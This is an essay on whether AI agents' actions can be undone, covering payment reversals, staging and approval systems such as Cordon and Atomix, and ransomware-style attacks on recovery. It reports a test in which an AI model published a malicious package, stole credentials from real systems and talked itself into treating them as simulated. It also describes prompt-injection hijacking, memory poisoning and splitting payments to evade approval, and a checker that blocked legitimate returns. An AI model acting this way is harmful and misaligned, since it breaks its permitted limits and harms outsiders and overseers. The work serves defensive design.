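An agent's mistake may not be valid grounds for a chargeback. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a legal briefing on US law, explains that a credit card payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. This arguably includes an agent that went beyond its instructions. Consumers have further grounds for a dispute if they did not accept the goods or the seller did not deliver them as agreed. In practice, a chargeback in such cases moves the cost of the agent's mistake to the seller, who did nothing wrong.

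Instant bank transfers give the payer much less protection. The Federal Reserve (2022) designed its FedNow service to settle payments between US banks immediately, at any hour. The law firm McGlinchey describes these payments as irrevocable. The service's operating procedures (Federal Reserve Banks, 2024) list a "Return Request" and a "Payment Return" as separate messages. The payer's bank can ask for the money back, but gets it only if the recipient's bank returns it.

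The payer's own bank is also unlikely to cover the loss. According to Mondaq's briefing, US law presumes that a consumer authorised an electronic transfer if they gave the agent their login, even if the agent exceeded their instructions. A business can be bound by a payment it never authorised if its bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith. If a shop's agent logs in correctly and sends $5,000 instead of $500, the shop has little basis for a claim against the bank.

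A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and most blockchains have no operator who can reverse an individual payment. Avalanche, one such network, advertises settlement in about a second and no chargebacks.

| Route | Who can reverse it | Time limit | Grounds | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment | The seller, or the cardholder's bank through a chargeback | About 120 days for a chargeback, by Spark's account | Fraud, or goods refused or not delivered as agreed | Usually the seller |
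| FedNow transfer | The recipient, by sending the money back | None, since the payer has no general right to a return | The recipient's agreement or a court order | The payer, unless the recipient agrees |
| Blockchain transfer | Whoever controls the receiving account, by making a new transfer | None | The recipient's agreement or a court order | The payer, unless the recipient agrees |

Bits about Money's *Finality does not exist in payments* argues that professionals treat finality as a probability, which depends on the payment system, the facts of the transaction, the relationship between the parties and the law. If a shop's agent sends a FedNow payment by mistake, a supplier that has dealt with the shop for ten years will probably return it the same day, but a stranger may have withdrawn the money before the shop notices. The shop can therefore judge its chances of recovering a payment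 better from a list of whom the agent can pay than from the name of the payment system.

### Refunds when agents pay

Several companies have built payment schemes for agents, and most leave refunds to the seller. Coinbase supports x402, a protocol that lets a program pay online as part of a web request. Coinbase warns that its two main kinds of x402 payment are irreversible once settled, which protects sellers from fraudulent reversals but means buyers must choose carefully whom they pay. A refund requires a new transfer from the seller. Coinbase's FAQ mentions escrow, which would hold the money until some condition is met, only as a possible future addition. Eco describes a system, released by Circle in 2025, that adds a dispute window to payments in the digital currency USDC.

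The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) has no refund procedure either, according to MPP's *Refunds*. With an ordinary charge, the seller receives the money immediately and decides whether to return any of it. With a session, the buyer deposits money in advance and the seller claims it as the work proceeds. If an agent deposits $10 and the seller claims $3, the other $7 returns to the buyer when the session closes. This return is dependable, but it covers only money the seller never claimed. Sellers who accept machine payments through the payment company Stripe can issue refunds with its usual tools, according to Stripe's *Machine payments*, but they still decide whether to do so.

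*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* (AP2) mainly covers how to prove what a user allowed. A user who won't be present for a purchase signs a set of limits beforehand, and the seller must check the order against them with ordinary code, not a language model. The signed records can later serve as evidence, but the protocol leaves disputes to others.

A signed authorisation can also count against the user. If a shop had signed a limit of 100 lamps, the seller should reject an order for 1,000. If it had signed only a spending limit of $15,000, an order for 1,000 lamps at $12 each would be within the limit, and the records would show that the shop had authorised it.

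American Express has promised to pay for some AI agents' mistakes, and *The next generation of commerce* sets out the planned terms. The cover applies to certain US credit cards and to agents registered with the company. The agent must have sent American Express a purchase instruction that the customer confirmed, and the customer must first try to return the goods, where possible. American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges that the error caused.

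Under the scheme American Express announced in April, a customer would have a clear claim if an agent ordered 1,000 lamps after the customer had confirmed an instruction to buy 100. A customer who asked for the "best" lamp might get nothing, because under the terms claims may fail if the instruction is subjective. Fortune (2026) reported at the time of the announcement that shopping by agents was still relatively uncommon, so there is little experience of how companies handle such claims.

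### An order for 1,000 lamps

Suppose the shop asks its agent to reorder 100 lamps at $12 each, and the agent orders and pays for 1,000. The 900 surplus lamps cost $10,800. How much of that the shop recovers depends on what the supplier has done by the time someone notices the mistake. The fees below are invented for illustration.

If an employee phones within an hour, the supplier can cancel the order for 900 lamps before dispatch, for a 2% fee of $216. By then the supplier may have told another retailer that it had no lamps left, and that retailer may have bought elsewhere.

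If nobody notices until the delivery arrives five days later, the shop has to return the lamps. The supplier charges 15% to restock them ($1,620), return shipping costs $600, and ten lamps, worth $120 in total, arrive broken. The shop gets $8,460 back after three weeks, during which it couldn't spend that money on other stock.

After a month, the supplier may refuse a return because it has replaced the 900 lamps and its warehouse is full. It might instead offer to resell them to another retailer at $7 each. The shop would receive $6,300 and pay $600 of that for transport. If the new buyer is a competitor in the same town, the shop would also have to compete with that retailer's cheaper lamps.

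| Remedy | Shop recovers | Shop loses | What else remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation within an hour | $10,584 (98%) | $216 | A retailer that the supplier turned away |
| Return after delivery | $8,460 (78%) | $2,340 | Three weeks without the money, and unwanted stock at the supplier |
| Resale after a month | $5,700 (53%) | $5,100 | A competitor with cheap lamps |

All three remedies are compensation, and each costs more than the one before because more people have acted on the order. The supplier may also trust the shop less, which would affect the shop long after its accounts had balanced. The supplier might ask for a phone call before accepting large orders, or stop offering 30 days to pay.

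Paying by card would not help much, because the supplier delivered exactly what the agent ordered and the shop could hardly claim that the goods were not as agreed. If the shop won a chargeback anyway and kept the lamps, the supplier could sue for the price.

### A transfer of tokens

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde made a similar mistake with cryptocurrency. Its maker, Nik Pash (writing as pashpashpash), describes the error in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. He had given the agent a Twitter account and a wallet containing $50,000. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sent it to people who begged for money online.

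One session crashed because a tool's name exceeded the 200-character limit. Pash started a new session and had the agent read its old conversations. The agent picked up the habit of giving tokens away, but didn't learn that it already owned 52 million of them. When someone asked for about $320, the agent bought roughly that amount in tokens, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent everything.

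Pash valued the tokens at roughly $450,000, and the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000. The recipient reportedly sold them for about $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers, according to SolanaFloor. If the recipient had handed over the proceeds, Pash would have recovered about 9% of the tokens' paper value. The tokens now belonged to buyers who had done nothing wrong, and their price later rose until the same quantity was worth almost $550,000.

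Pash writes that the wallet soon held over $300,000 anyway, because it earned a fee on every trade and the mistake had attracted traders, but another owner could not count on such fees. The case is also a reason to be cautious about reported losses, since nobody could have sold the tokens all at once for anything near $441,000.

### Effects that spread to other people and systems

Many companies let software respond to orders and messages, which leaves less time to cancel cheaply. The lamp supplier's system might accept the agent's order at two in the morning, detect that stock is low and order 900 replacements from a factory. The factory's system might then buy materials. By nine o'clock, when a shop employee phones to cancel, three companies would have made commitments. The shop has no contract with the factory and may not know that it exists.

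Bookings can also displace people, such as the customer who lost a waiting-list place at the Australian gym. As with the airline seats, cancelling a booking doesn't help anyone already turned away. If an agent takes a clinic's last appointment and gives it up an hour later, a patient who called in between still won't have got it.

Published software can spread further, because strangers' computers may install and run it automatically. This happened during a test of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The model had to break into a fictional company's network and find hidden text. It was told that it had no internet access, but the people running the test had left a connection open by mistake.

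The model found instructions for the fictional company's new developers to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. It expected the company's computers to install any package with that name, so it registered an email address and a PyPI account and published one containing malicious code.

The package was publicly available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a scanner at a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware. The hidden code sent the company's credentials to a collection point the model had set up, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that everything was simulated.

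PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, which stopped new downloads but did not help the 15 systems that had already run the code. Resetting the test environment would not help them either. The security company can replace its stolen credentials only once it knows about the intrusion. Anthropic found this incident and two others in a review that began on 23 July, and notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic also informed PyPI, but in its account it doesn't mention contacting the owners of the other 14 systems.

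Anthropic ran the model without the monitoring and filters it applies to its public models, and claims those safeguards would have blocked the attack. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary agents publish harmful code, but better evidence of how little time a publisher has to withdraw it.

### Losses that money can repair

Companies can reply that the law and insurance already deal with most of these losses, since businesses use refunds, damages and insurance claims to handle ordering mistakes made by people. This is a good answer for the lamps. The shop's loss after a resale is $5,100, and an insurance payment of that amount would leave the shop almost as well off as before.

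It is less clear who has to pay when an agent makes the mistake. According to Mondaq's briefing, it is largely settled between customers and banks that the customer is responsible for what an agent does with their login, but disputes between a user and the company that provides the agent have no such answer. Greenwood's *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce* notes that there are arguments for holding the consumer, the agent or the seller responsible, and that no definitive ruling decides between them.

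It can also be hard to prove what a shopper authorised. Wagner and Mushahwar, in *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, imagine a shopper who asks an agent for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair they would never have chosen. The bank may be able to see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Bankers discussed this problem at a conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Chargebacks911, which handles payment disputes and sells software for doing so, also warns that card networks have launched agent payments without settling how disputes will work, as The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce* reports. The company has an interest in the warning, but the lawyers and analysts describe much the same gap. Wagner and Mushahwar advise companies to review their contracts and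 insurance before an incident, and to check that they can obtain the agent's logs.

Compensation covers the price of unwanted goods, fees, transport, lost profit and the cost of replacing stolen credentials. It covers delay less well, because a small shop rarely claims for the hours its staff spend on the phone. It can't restore the weeks a patient lost while an illness got worse, or a supplier's trust in the shop.

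Compensation also requires someone to make a claim. The shop can do so because it knows that it lost $5,100 and has the invoices. But the retailer that the supplier turned away doesn't know that an agent's mistake emptied the supplier's shelves, and the patient who called the clinic doesn't know that the last appointment was free again an hour later. An insurance policy can support the argument in the shop's safety case that an ordering error won't bankrupt the business, but it isn't evidence that outsiders like the retailer and the patient will be no worse off.

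## Holding outward actions back until they are checked

If the shop's order for 1,000 lamps had waited an hour in a queue, an employee could have corrected the quantity before the supplier turned another retailer away. Delaying actions is an old technique, and the main technical answer to effects that nobody can undo. Gray's cash machine dispenses nothing until the transaction commits, and Gmail's undo button works because Gmail waits a few seconds before sending. Several systems from 2026 hold an agent's actions for longer, until the actions pass a check or a person approves them. The confinement premise is true of those actions while they wait, because they haven't reached anyone.

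### Checking a whole task with Cordon

Cordon, the system that Chen and colleagues built, sits between an agent and its tools and treats a whole task as one transaction.

1. Cordon prepares the task's effects without making them real. When the agent edits or deletes a file, the change goes into a shadow copy of the workspace. The agent sees its own changes when it reads the files again, so it can edit a program and then run it. When the agent sends a message or calls an outside service, Cordon puts the action in an outbox with its destination, its contents and a record of where the contents came from.
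2. Cordon validates the local changes and the waiting actions together.
3. If the task passes, Cordon commits it by copying the changes to the real workspace and releasing the approved actions. Otherwise it aborts the task, which discards the shadow copy and cancels whatever is in the outbox.

STRATUS, by contrast, judges a repair after making it on the live system. Cordon's condition for committing a task T is:

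commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Cₜ is the set of constraints at that moment, which are the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy. E is the set of outward actions, and W and D are the local writes and deletions. In words, a task may commit only if it satisfies the current constraints, all its outward actions are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still reverse every local change.

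Cordon's own records show whether an action is still waiting and whether a change is reversible. Deciding whether the task is valid is harder. Cordon's rules forbid actions such as sending anything derived from a secret to an unauthorised destination, or changing sensitive files because of untrusted text.

Take the agent that summarises a log containing a key for its team's chat channel, here on Slack. When the agent reads the log, Cordon treats the result as containing a secret. It then records that the summary came from the log and that the message came from the summary, and holds the message in the outbox. The records now form a path:

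log → summary → Slack message

During validation, Cordon finds this path from the secret to the channel and blocks the message if the channel isn't authorised to receive the secret. Cordon doesn't have to find the key in the text, so it can also catch a summary that contains the key in encoded form.

Chen and colleagues argue that a check on a single call can't do this reliably. Suppose two agents try to send the same Slack message, but one took the text from a public status page and the other from the secret log. A filter that checks only the message has to treat both the same way, so it gets one of them wrong.

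Following the path can also lead Cordon to hold back a harmless message, such as a summary that reports only that the server ran out of memory, because it comes from the log that contains the key. If the log isn't labelled as secret, Cordon has no basis for stopping either message.

### How well Cordon worked

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon with one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 45 risky workflows that they built themselves. Without protection, the agent committed a violation in all 45, and Cordon stopped every one. Defences adapted from existing approaches, such as prompt filters, sandboxes and output scanners, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only after the violation had taken effect.

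In one workflow, the agent read a setup note and ran a routine-looking command that also added data to a sensitive settings file for remote logins. In another, a clean-up command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted more files than the policy allowed. Cordon could stop both because it ran the commands on a copy and checked what they had changed.

The test favours Cordon because the researchers chose risks that mostly become visible only across several steps, which is what Cordon checks for. They also adapted the competing defences themselves. Every workflow was risky, so a system that blocked everything would also have scored 45 out of 45.

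Results on ordinary tasks suggest that Cordon doesn't block everything. The agent scored 90.0% on a set of customer service tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and it scored 100% on a set of terminal tasks either way. A stricter test would pair each risky workflow with a harmless one that looks almost the same.

Discarding a shadow copy was also more reliable than repairing real files. The researchers ran 15 trials in which a step failed and the software had to undo it. The task could continue in all 15 after Cordon's rollback but in none after Git's restore command, which left a median of 73 differences. Resetting Git and deleting untracked files worked in 12 trials but failed when the step had changed a file's permissions.

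Cordon increased the average task time from 25.55 seconds to 31.35 when the test approved every request. The delay is small if someone answers within seconds, but a message that an agent writes at 2 a.m. may wait until 9 a.m. for approval.

### Waiting for earlier work with Atomix

A message can be correct when an agent writes it but wrong by the time it is sent, because another agent has changed something in between. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) addresses both this problem and failures partway through a task.

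Atomix gives each piece of work a number, called an epoch, that fixes its place in the order. It also keeps a frontier for each resource, such as a customer's order, which marks how far the earlier work on that resource has finished. When the agent has finished a group of actions, Atomix seals the group so that nothing more can join it. The sealed group T may commit only when:

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r in R(T)

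R(T) is everything the group has read or may change, and e(T) is its highest epoch. Suppose one of the shop's agents is cancelling an order at epoch 7, while another is changing its delivery address at epoch 8 and is about to email the customer a confirmation. Atomix holds the email until the cancellation commits or aborts. If it commits, the second agent has been working from an outdated version of the order, so Atomix drops the email and has the agent try again with the current version.

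Atomix delays local changes that can wait and outward actions that nobody can reverse, but it runs reversible outside actions immediately and compensates for them if the group aborts. In the paper's example, an agent books a hotel, a flight and a car, then emails the traveller. Atomix attempts the bookings immediately, but it holds the email and returns a "queued" reply to the agent. If the flight booking fails, Atomix discards the email and cancels the other bookings in reverse order, as in a saga, though any cancellation fee remains.

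To test recovery, Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail while GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, worked on customer service tasks for a retailer. With Atomix, the agent completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes. With six other methods, it completed between 0% and 7%. But it completed 16 of 30 when the method was to restore a checkpoint and replay the work, so on these tasks Atomix did about as well as a method that doesn't hold any actions back.

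The difference appeared when the researchers tested emails. They set up 500 cases in which the agent's work failed, timed out or became outdated, so its email should never have been sent.

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly classed | 300 |

Each method also sent all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older methods that hold actions back matched Atomix's zero once the researchers had written special code for email, so the benefit comes from waiting and is not specific to Atomix.

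The last row of the table shows why it matters to classify actions correctly. Atomix sent 60% of the wrong emails when its settings did not mark email as irreversible. Sufi's many corrections to the draft labels suggest that classification mistakes like this are likely.

Atomix also doesn't check whether an action is a good idea. If the shop's agent finished its work without errors, Atomix would release the order for 1,000 lamps as soon as no earlier work was blocking it. Developers can add their own check just before commit, such as a limit on quantities, but they have to think of it beforehand.

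### Refusing actions that lack a good undo

POLAR, from Kang and colleagues, refuses an action rather than holding it if any step in undoing it scores below 0.80. The person who writes the rules for a tool gives each reversal a score between 0 and 1, based on how confident they are in it.

| What the rules contain | Score of the step |
|---|---|
| An exact inverse | w |
| A reversal that works only under some condition | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
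| Compensation that loses something, such as a fee | w × (1 − loss) |
| An action that permanently uses something up | 0 |
| An effect on an outside party | 0 |

With a weight of 0.95, a cancellation that loses 10% scores 0.855 and passes, while one that loses 20% scores 0.76 and fails. Setting the threshold therefore partly means deciding how large a fee is acceptable. In one log of airline tasks, 36.6% of the decisions had an option that passed at a threshold of 0.80, and all of them had one at 0.50.

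POLAR's clearest gains were on the airline tasks, where the average scores of four models rose by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. The search for a reversal probably did not cause these gains. When Kang and colleagues removed most of the rules, so that POLAR refused nearly every change, one model's airline score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full rules. Refusing nearly every change may help because a weak model that changes nothing makes fewer mistakes.

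On the retail tasks, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods. It blocked 150 returns attempted by the model gpt-oss-120B, whose average score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked returns because they affect an outside party. But a return reverses a purchase, so a rule that protects customers from irreversible actions can also stop them from undoing their own purchases.

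POLAR can also ask for confirmation instead of refusing, which might avoid this problem. Kang and colleagues don't report how well that works, because their records for it are incomplete.

### Counting the requests for approval

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often a gate based on their classes R0 to R4 would require a person's approval. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and marked each call where the gate would have paused. The table compares their session rule, which checks for leaks once the agent has read data, with simpler rules.

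| When the gate asks | Attack actions caught, out of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Successful harmless runs without a request, out of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| For writes but not reads | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Under the session rule | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |
| Under the session rule, with web requests as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 | 119 |

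The session rule's advantage disappears when the gate counts web requests as ordinary reading (bottom row). The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for watching web requests than for the rest of the rule.

The number of requests was already high, though. The session rule would have paused about 22% of all calls in the harmless runs, and only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without interrupting anyone. Asking only about severe actions cut the requests by more than 40% but missed 20 of the 29 attack actions.

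Nobody answered these requests, and the replay continued as though the agent had never paused. The results show when the gate would have sent a request, but not whether a person would have refused it or what the agent would have tried next. They also come from one model, and newer agents may take different actions.

### Actions that cannot wait

An agent can continue after a "queued" reply only if it doesn't need the real result. If the shop's agent books a courier and then has to email the tracking number, holding the booking also holds up the email. Atomix avoids this by making reversible bookings immediately, but outsiders can then act on them before the check, as with the clinic's last appointment.

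Web searches are harder to hold back because the agent needs the results to continue, but a search that discloses a customer's illness can't be undone. Someone has to allow or block the search before the rest of the task exists, so Cordon's check on the whole task can't help with that decision. Cordon's command sandbox blocks network access by default and lets approved tools reach only listed sites, which limits who can receive the data but may also keep the agent from finding the answer.

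Conversations have the same difficulty. If the agent needs a supplier's price before it can order, it must send the question first. A company can split the job into two transactions, one for the question and one for the order, and check the order before releasing it, but by then the supplier knows what the company wants to buy.

Waiting can also make a correct action wrong. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans to put a data snapshot into use after reading that it passed its checks. Before the agent acts, the snapshot may fail a later check, which makes the plan unsafe, or its record may gain a routine audit note, which doesn't matter. Both events change the record's version number, so a guard that compares only version numbers would stop the agent either way. The longer a company holds an action, the more often it has to tell such changes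 apart.

### What people do with approval requests

Holding actions for a person's approval helps only if the person refuses the bad ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

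One group had to approve or deny every action. They approved 96 of the 238 unrequested actions they saw (40%), even though each request described the action in plain language. Some of these actions were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed. Excluding that call, they still approved about 32%. Twelve of the 34 allowed the permanent deletion, and seven allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling.

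Another group could set rules in advance that allowed a kind of action, required the agent to ask first, or banned it. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than a fully randomized one. No real money or files were at stake, which may have made everyone more willing to approve.

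People also become less attentive as requests accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure doesn't by itself show carelessness. The software blog Hyrax describes a more direct test by Anthropic, in which people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The share they caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while Anthropic's automatic classifier caught 89%. Anthropic uses these results to promote the classifier.

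The wording of an approval request matters too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in commercial products show only a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of 290 reports of agents damaging files partly to requests that did not show what the command would do, and 80 to users who had let the agent proceed without asking.

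A company could improve this by holding a finished message or order and showing it to the reviewer. An employee can judge "1,000 lamps for $12,000" much more easily than the command that places the order. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission requests should also show whether the user can recover from the action. That could direct attention to the few actions that matter most, but if an irreversible action were wrongly labeled as recoverable, people might approve it.

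Reducing the number of approval requests is also risky, because people review only the actions that trigger a request. In tests reported in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attacker could always get a large payment through by splitting it into small ones that needed no approval. A limit on the total stopped this completely. The shop would need a similar limit on lamps, or an agent could place ten orders of 100 without anyone seeing a request.

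### After the release

Holding an action back doesn't make it any easier to undo after it is released. If an employee approves an email with the wrong customer's address, Cordon can do no more about it than an ordinary mail program. Chen and colleagues leave released actions to audit and compensation. Cordon's records can help with both because they contain each action's destination, contents and approval, but they cover only actions that passed through Cordon. If a tool makes a change that Cordon doesn't observe, Cordon can't hold it back.

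Releasing several actions together can also fail partway. Suppose the shop's agent has a supplier payment and a courier booking waiting, and both are approved. The bank accepts the payment, but the courier's system is down and every retry fails. The shop has paid for goods it can't collect. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that no software between the agent and its tools can prevent this unless the bank and the courier both support a shared way to commit both actions or neither. Atomix stops retrying after a while and records which action went out and which failed. The shop's staff then have to find another courier or ask the supplier for a refund.

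## Recovery claims when the agent may be hijacked

An attacker who hijacks an agent through prompt injection can choose the most harmful action, whereas nobody chooses the outcome when a courier's system fails halfway through a release. Anthropic writes that its safeguards against such attacks are no guarantee, so a cautious company can assume in its safety case that an attack has already succeeded. The company then has to show only that the damage is limited whatever the agent does with its access, not that the agent will behave well.

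A recovery claim that covers hijacking is easier to check in one respect, because an employee can list what the agent's login allows, while nobody can predict how a model will respond to every text it might read.

### The worst action the permissions allow

Suppose the online shop's agent makes 1,000 calls a week with three tools. The last column gives the most one call could cost after staff have recovered what they can. All figures are invented.

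| Tool | Calls per week | Largest loss from one call |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the label program | 950 | $0, because saved copies cover it |
| Refund a customer, up to $200 | 45 | $200 |
| Send an email with attachments | 5 | $40,000, if the whole customer file goes to a stranger |

If mistakes were equally likely on every call, and each one caused the largest loss possible with that tool, the average mistake would cost:

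(950 × $0 + 45 × $200 + 5 × $40,000) ÷ 1,000 = $209

An attacker who hijacked the agent would choose to send the email, causing a $40,000 loss, even though the agent rarely sends one. Anthropic's average of 0.8% irreversible calls is of little use here because an attacker needs only one such call, and the agent's permissions determine whether it is available.

As with payments split up to avoid approval, the shop also needs a limit on total refunds, because 300 refunds of $200 in one night would cost $60,000. A $1,000 daily limit bounds the loss as long as staff check the refunds every morning.

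The shop can often reduce the worst-case loss and still leave most of the work to the agent. If an employee sent the five weekly emails instead of the agent, the agent would keep 99.5% of its work, and the largest loss from one call would fall from $40,000 to $200.

### How an attacker defeats each premise

The best evidence of how attackers treat recovery comes from ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data so that criminals can charge for the key. A victim with a working backup has much less reason to pay, so the criminals have a strong motive to make the restore fail.

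The simplest way for an attacker to defeat a recovery claim is to target records that the snapshots don't cover. If snapshots cover 99% of the records an agent can change, a random error will hit an uncovered record about 1% of the time, but an attacker who knows which records are uncovered can target them every time. *Irreversible Agent Actions Without Rollback Path*, an entry in the security company Pillar Security's list of risks, describes a hypothetical case in which a poisoned support ticket causes an agent to delete customer records at a company with neither soft deletion nor a backup.

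Attackers also target backups. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, ransomware groups "actively targeted backup infrastructure" and deleted backups from cloud storage. It doesn't give a percentage. According to a leaflet from Japan's Saitama Prefectural Police, about 95% of the companies hit in the first half of 2025 had backups, but only about 15% could restore their data, mainly because the attackers had encrypted the backups too. In the force's earlier leaflet, the figures for 2024 were about 90% and 26%.

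These samples are small. Police in Japan confirmed 123 ransomware cases in the first half of 2026, seven more than a year before, according to Jiji Press' *Ransomware Cases in Japan Hit Record High in Jan.-June* (2026). The 15% therefore comes from at most 116 cases. Companies that restored their data easily may also have been less likely to call the police.

Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a larger survey of 2,158 victims in 17 countries, reports a much better result. Of those whose data the attackers had encrypted, 66% used backups to recover, up from 54% the year before. But 48% paid and got data back, so at least 14% did both, and using a backup doesn't mean recovering everything from it. Sophos sells security products, and the organisations it surveyed had 100 to 5,000 employees, so they may have better backups than smaller ones. The two sources disagree widely about how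 often backups survive, but both describe many victims who could not rely on them, and PocketOS lost access to its backups even without an attacker.

An attacker can also delay discovery. Mandiant found that intruders had typically been inside a network for 14 days before anyone detected them, and for 122 days in espionage cases. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days and monthly backups for 89. If an attacker corrupted records on the first day, all the clean daily backups could expire before anyone detected the attack in a typical case, and all the clean backups of any kind could expire in a typical espionage case. But Mandiant's figures count from the break-in, and if the intruder only looks around for the first few weeks, backups made during that time are clean.

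Tochigi Prefectural Police warned in October 2025 that some attackers break in after a company closes on Friday and finish encrypting its data before Monday morning. A 48-hour undo window that began on Friday evening would have expired by then. The police added that attackers erase logs, which staff need to work out when the damage began.

Choosing a date to restore to is harder when the agent has a long-term memory. *Always-On Agents* describes harmful text that enters such a memory during an ordinary interaction and takes effect much later, after the attacker's session has ended. Suppose an attacker uses a complaint to plant text in the memory of the shop's agent on 3 March, and the agent deletes orders because of it on 20 March. Restoring everything to 19 March would recover the orders but also the planted text, so the agent may delete the orders again. Staff need to find out when the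 text arrived as well as when the damage began.

Even with clean copies, restoring after an attack takes longer than restoring after a mistake, because staff must first find out how the attacker got in and replace the logins the attacker may know. In a survey of Japanese organisations attacked in 2025, only slightly more than half had recovered within a month, and more than half had spent at least 10 million yen, according to a national police report that Nara Prefectural Police republished. Only about 18% had a plan for keeping the business running during a cyberattack. An organisation that has rehearsed a two-hour restore after a bad migration may need longer after an attack.

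Finally, an attacker can cause harm that no backup can undo, such as stealing data and threatening to publish it. CyberScoop's *The ransomware economy is shifting toward straight-up data extortion* reports that extortion by theft alone grew from about 2% of the financially motivated incidents Google's analysts observed in 2020 to more than 15% in 2025. Attackers also combine theft with encryption. Google Threat Intelligence Group suspected data theft in 77% of the ransomware intrusions it analysed for 2025, up from 57% the year before, but cautions that these intrusions came mainly from Mandiant's own cases.

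Sophos found far less of it. Only 2% of its respondents described extortion without encryption, down from 6% in the previous survey, while another 16% had data both encrypted and stolen. These two groups make up about 31% of respondents if we exclude those who stopped the attack. Sophos and Google may differ because they counted different victims, since a company that suffered only a theft might not call itself a ransomware victim. It is uncertain whether extortion by theft alone is growing everywhere, but a substantial share of attackers can already demand money from a victim with perfect backups.

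### Where ransomware is a poor guide

A hijacked agent resembles a ransomware intruder mainly in how it gets access. According to Sophos, 79% of the attacks began with an attempt to obtain or misuse someone's login. An attacker who hijacks an agent already has a working login through the agent. Kutscher advises companies to keep backups outside the directory that manages staff accounts, on storage that nobody can alter for a set period. This protects against a hijacked agent just as well as against a human intruder.

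The comparison with ransomware is weaker for what happens next. Ransomware groups usually look for administrator rights and may explore a network for days, whereas an agent starts with only the permissions its owner gave it. An agent with narrow permissions can't reach the backups unless it finds a stronger credential, as PocketOS's agent did. An attacker who plants text in a complaint may also know very little about the shop's systems and have no way to see what the agent does.

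A hijacked agent could be worse than ransomware in other ways. A ransomware group has to announce itself to get paid, so the victim finds out. Someone who uses an agent to change the bank details on a few invoices has reason to stay hidden. Ransomware groups also need to keep the data recoverable if they want to sell the key, but a vandal who hijacks an agent has no such need.

None of the ransomware figures measure how often prompt injection succeeds or how often a hijacked agent attacks backups. Kutscher writes that most of the successful intrusions Mandiant saw in 2025 still came from ordinary human and systemic failures, and that Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as the year breaches resulted directly from AI. Trend Micro's *2026年上半期の脅威動向を分析* (2026) describes a July 2026 report of ransomware run by an AI agent, but that agent belonged to the attacker. The figures are good evidence that attackers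 try to prevent recovery when doing so benefits them, but we can infer little from them about how often attackers will do this through someone else's agent.

### From "all actions are reversible" to a bounded claim

A company can't defend the claim that "all agent actions are reversible", because an attacker needs to find only one exception. It can defend a narrower claim that names the state, the principal (whoever is using their authority to act), the time limit, the loss it accepts and the effects it excludes. For the shop, the claim might read as follows.

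| Part of the claim | The shop's version |
|---|---|
| State | The records in the order database |
| Principal | The support agent, using only its own login, may change any of them; a manager with a separate login restores them |
| Time limit | Staff notice within 14 days and finish the restore within four hours |
| Accepted loss | Up to one hour of genuine changes to each damaged record, and four hours without the database |
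| Excluded effects | Emails, payments, courier bookings, disclosure of anything the agent can read, and anything outsiders do because of a wrong record |

The last exclusion is easy to forget. If the agent changes 200 addresses and the shop posts the parcels before anyone notices, restoring the addresses doesn't bring the parcels back.

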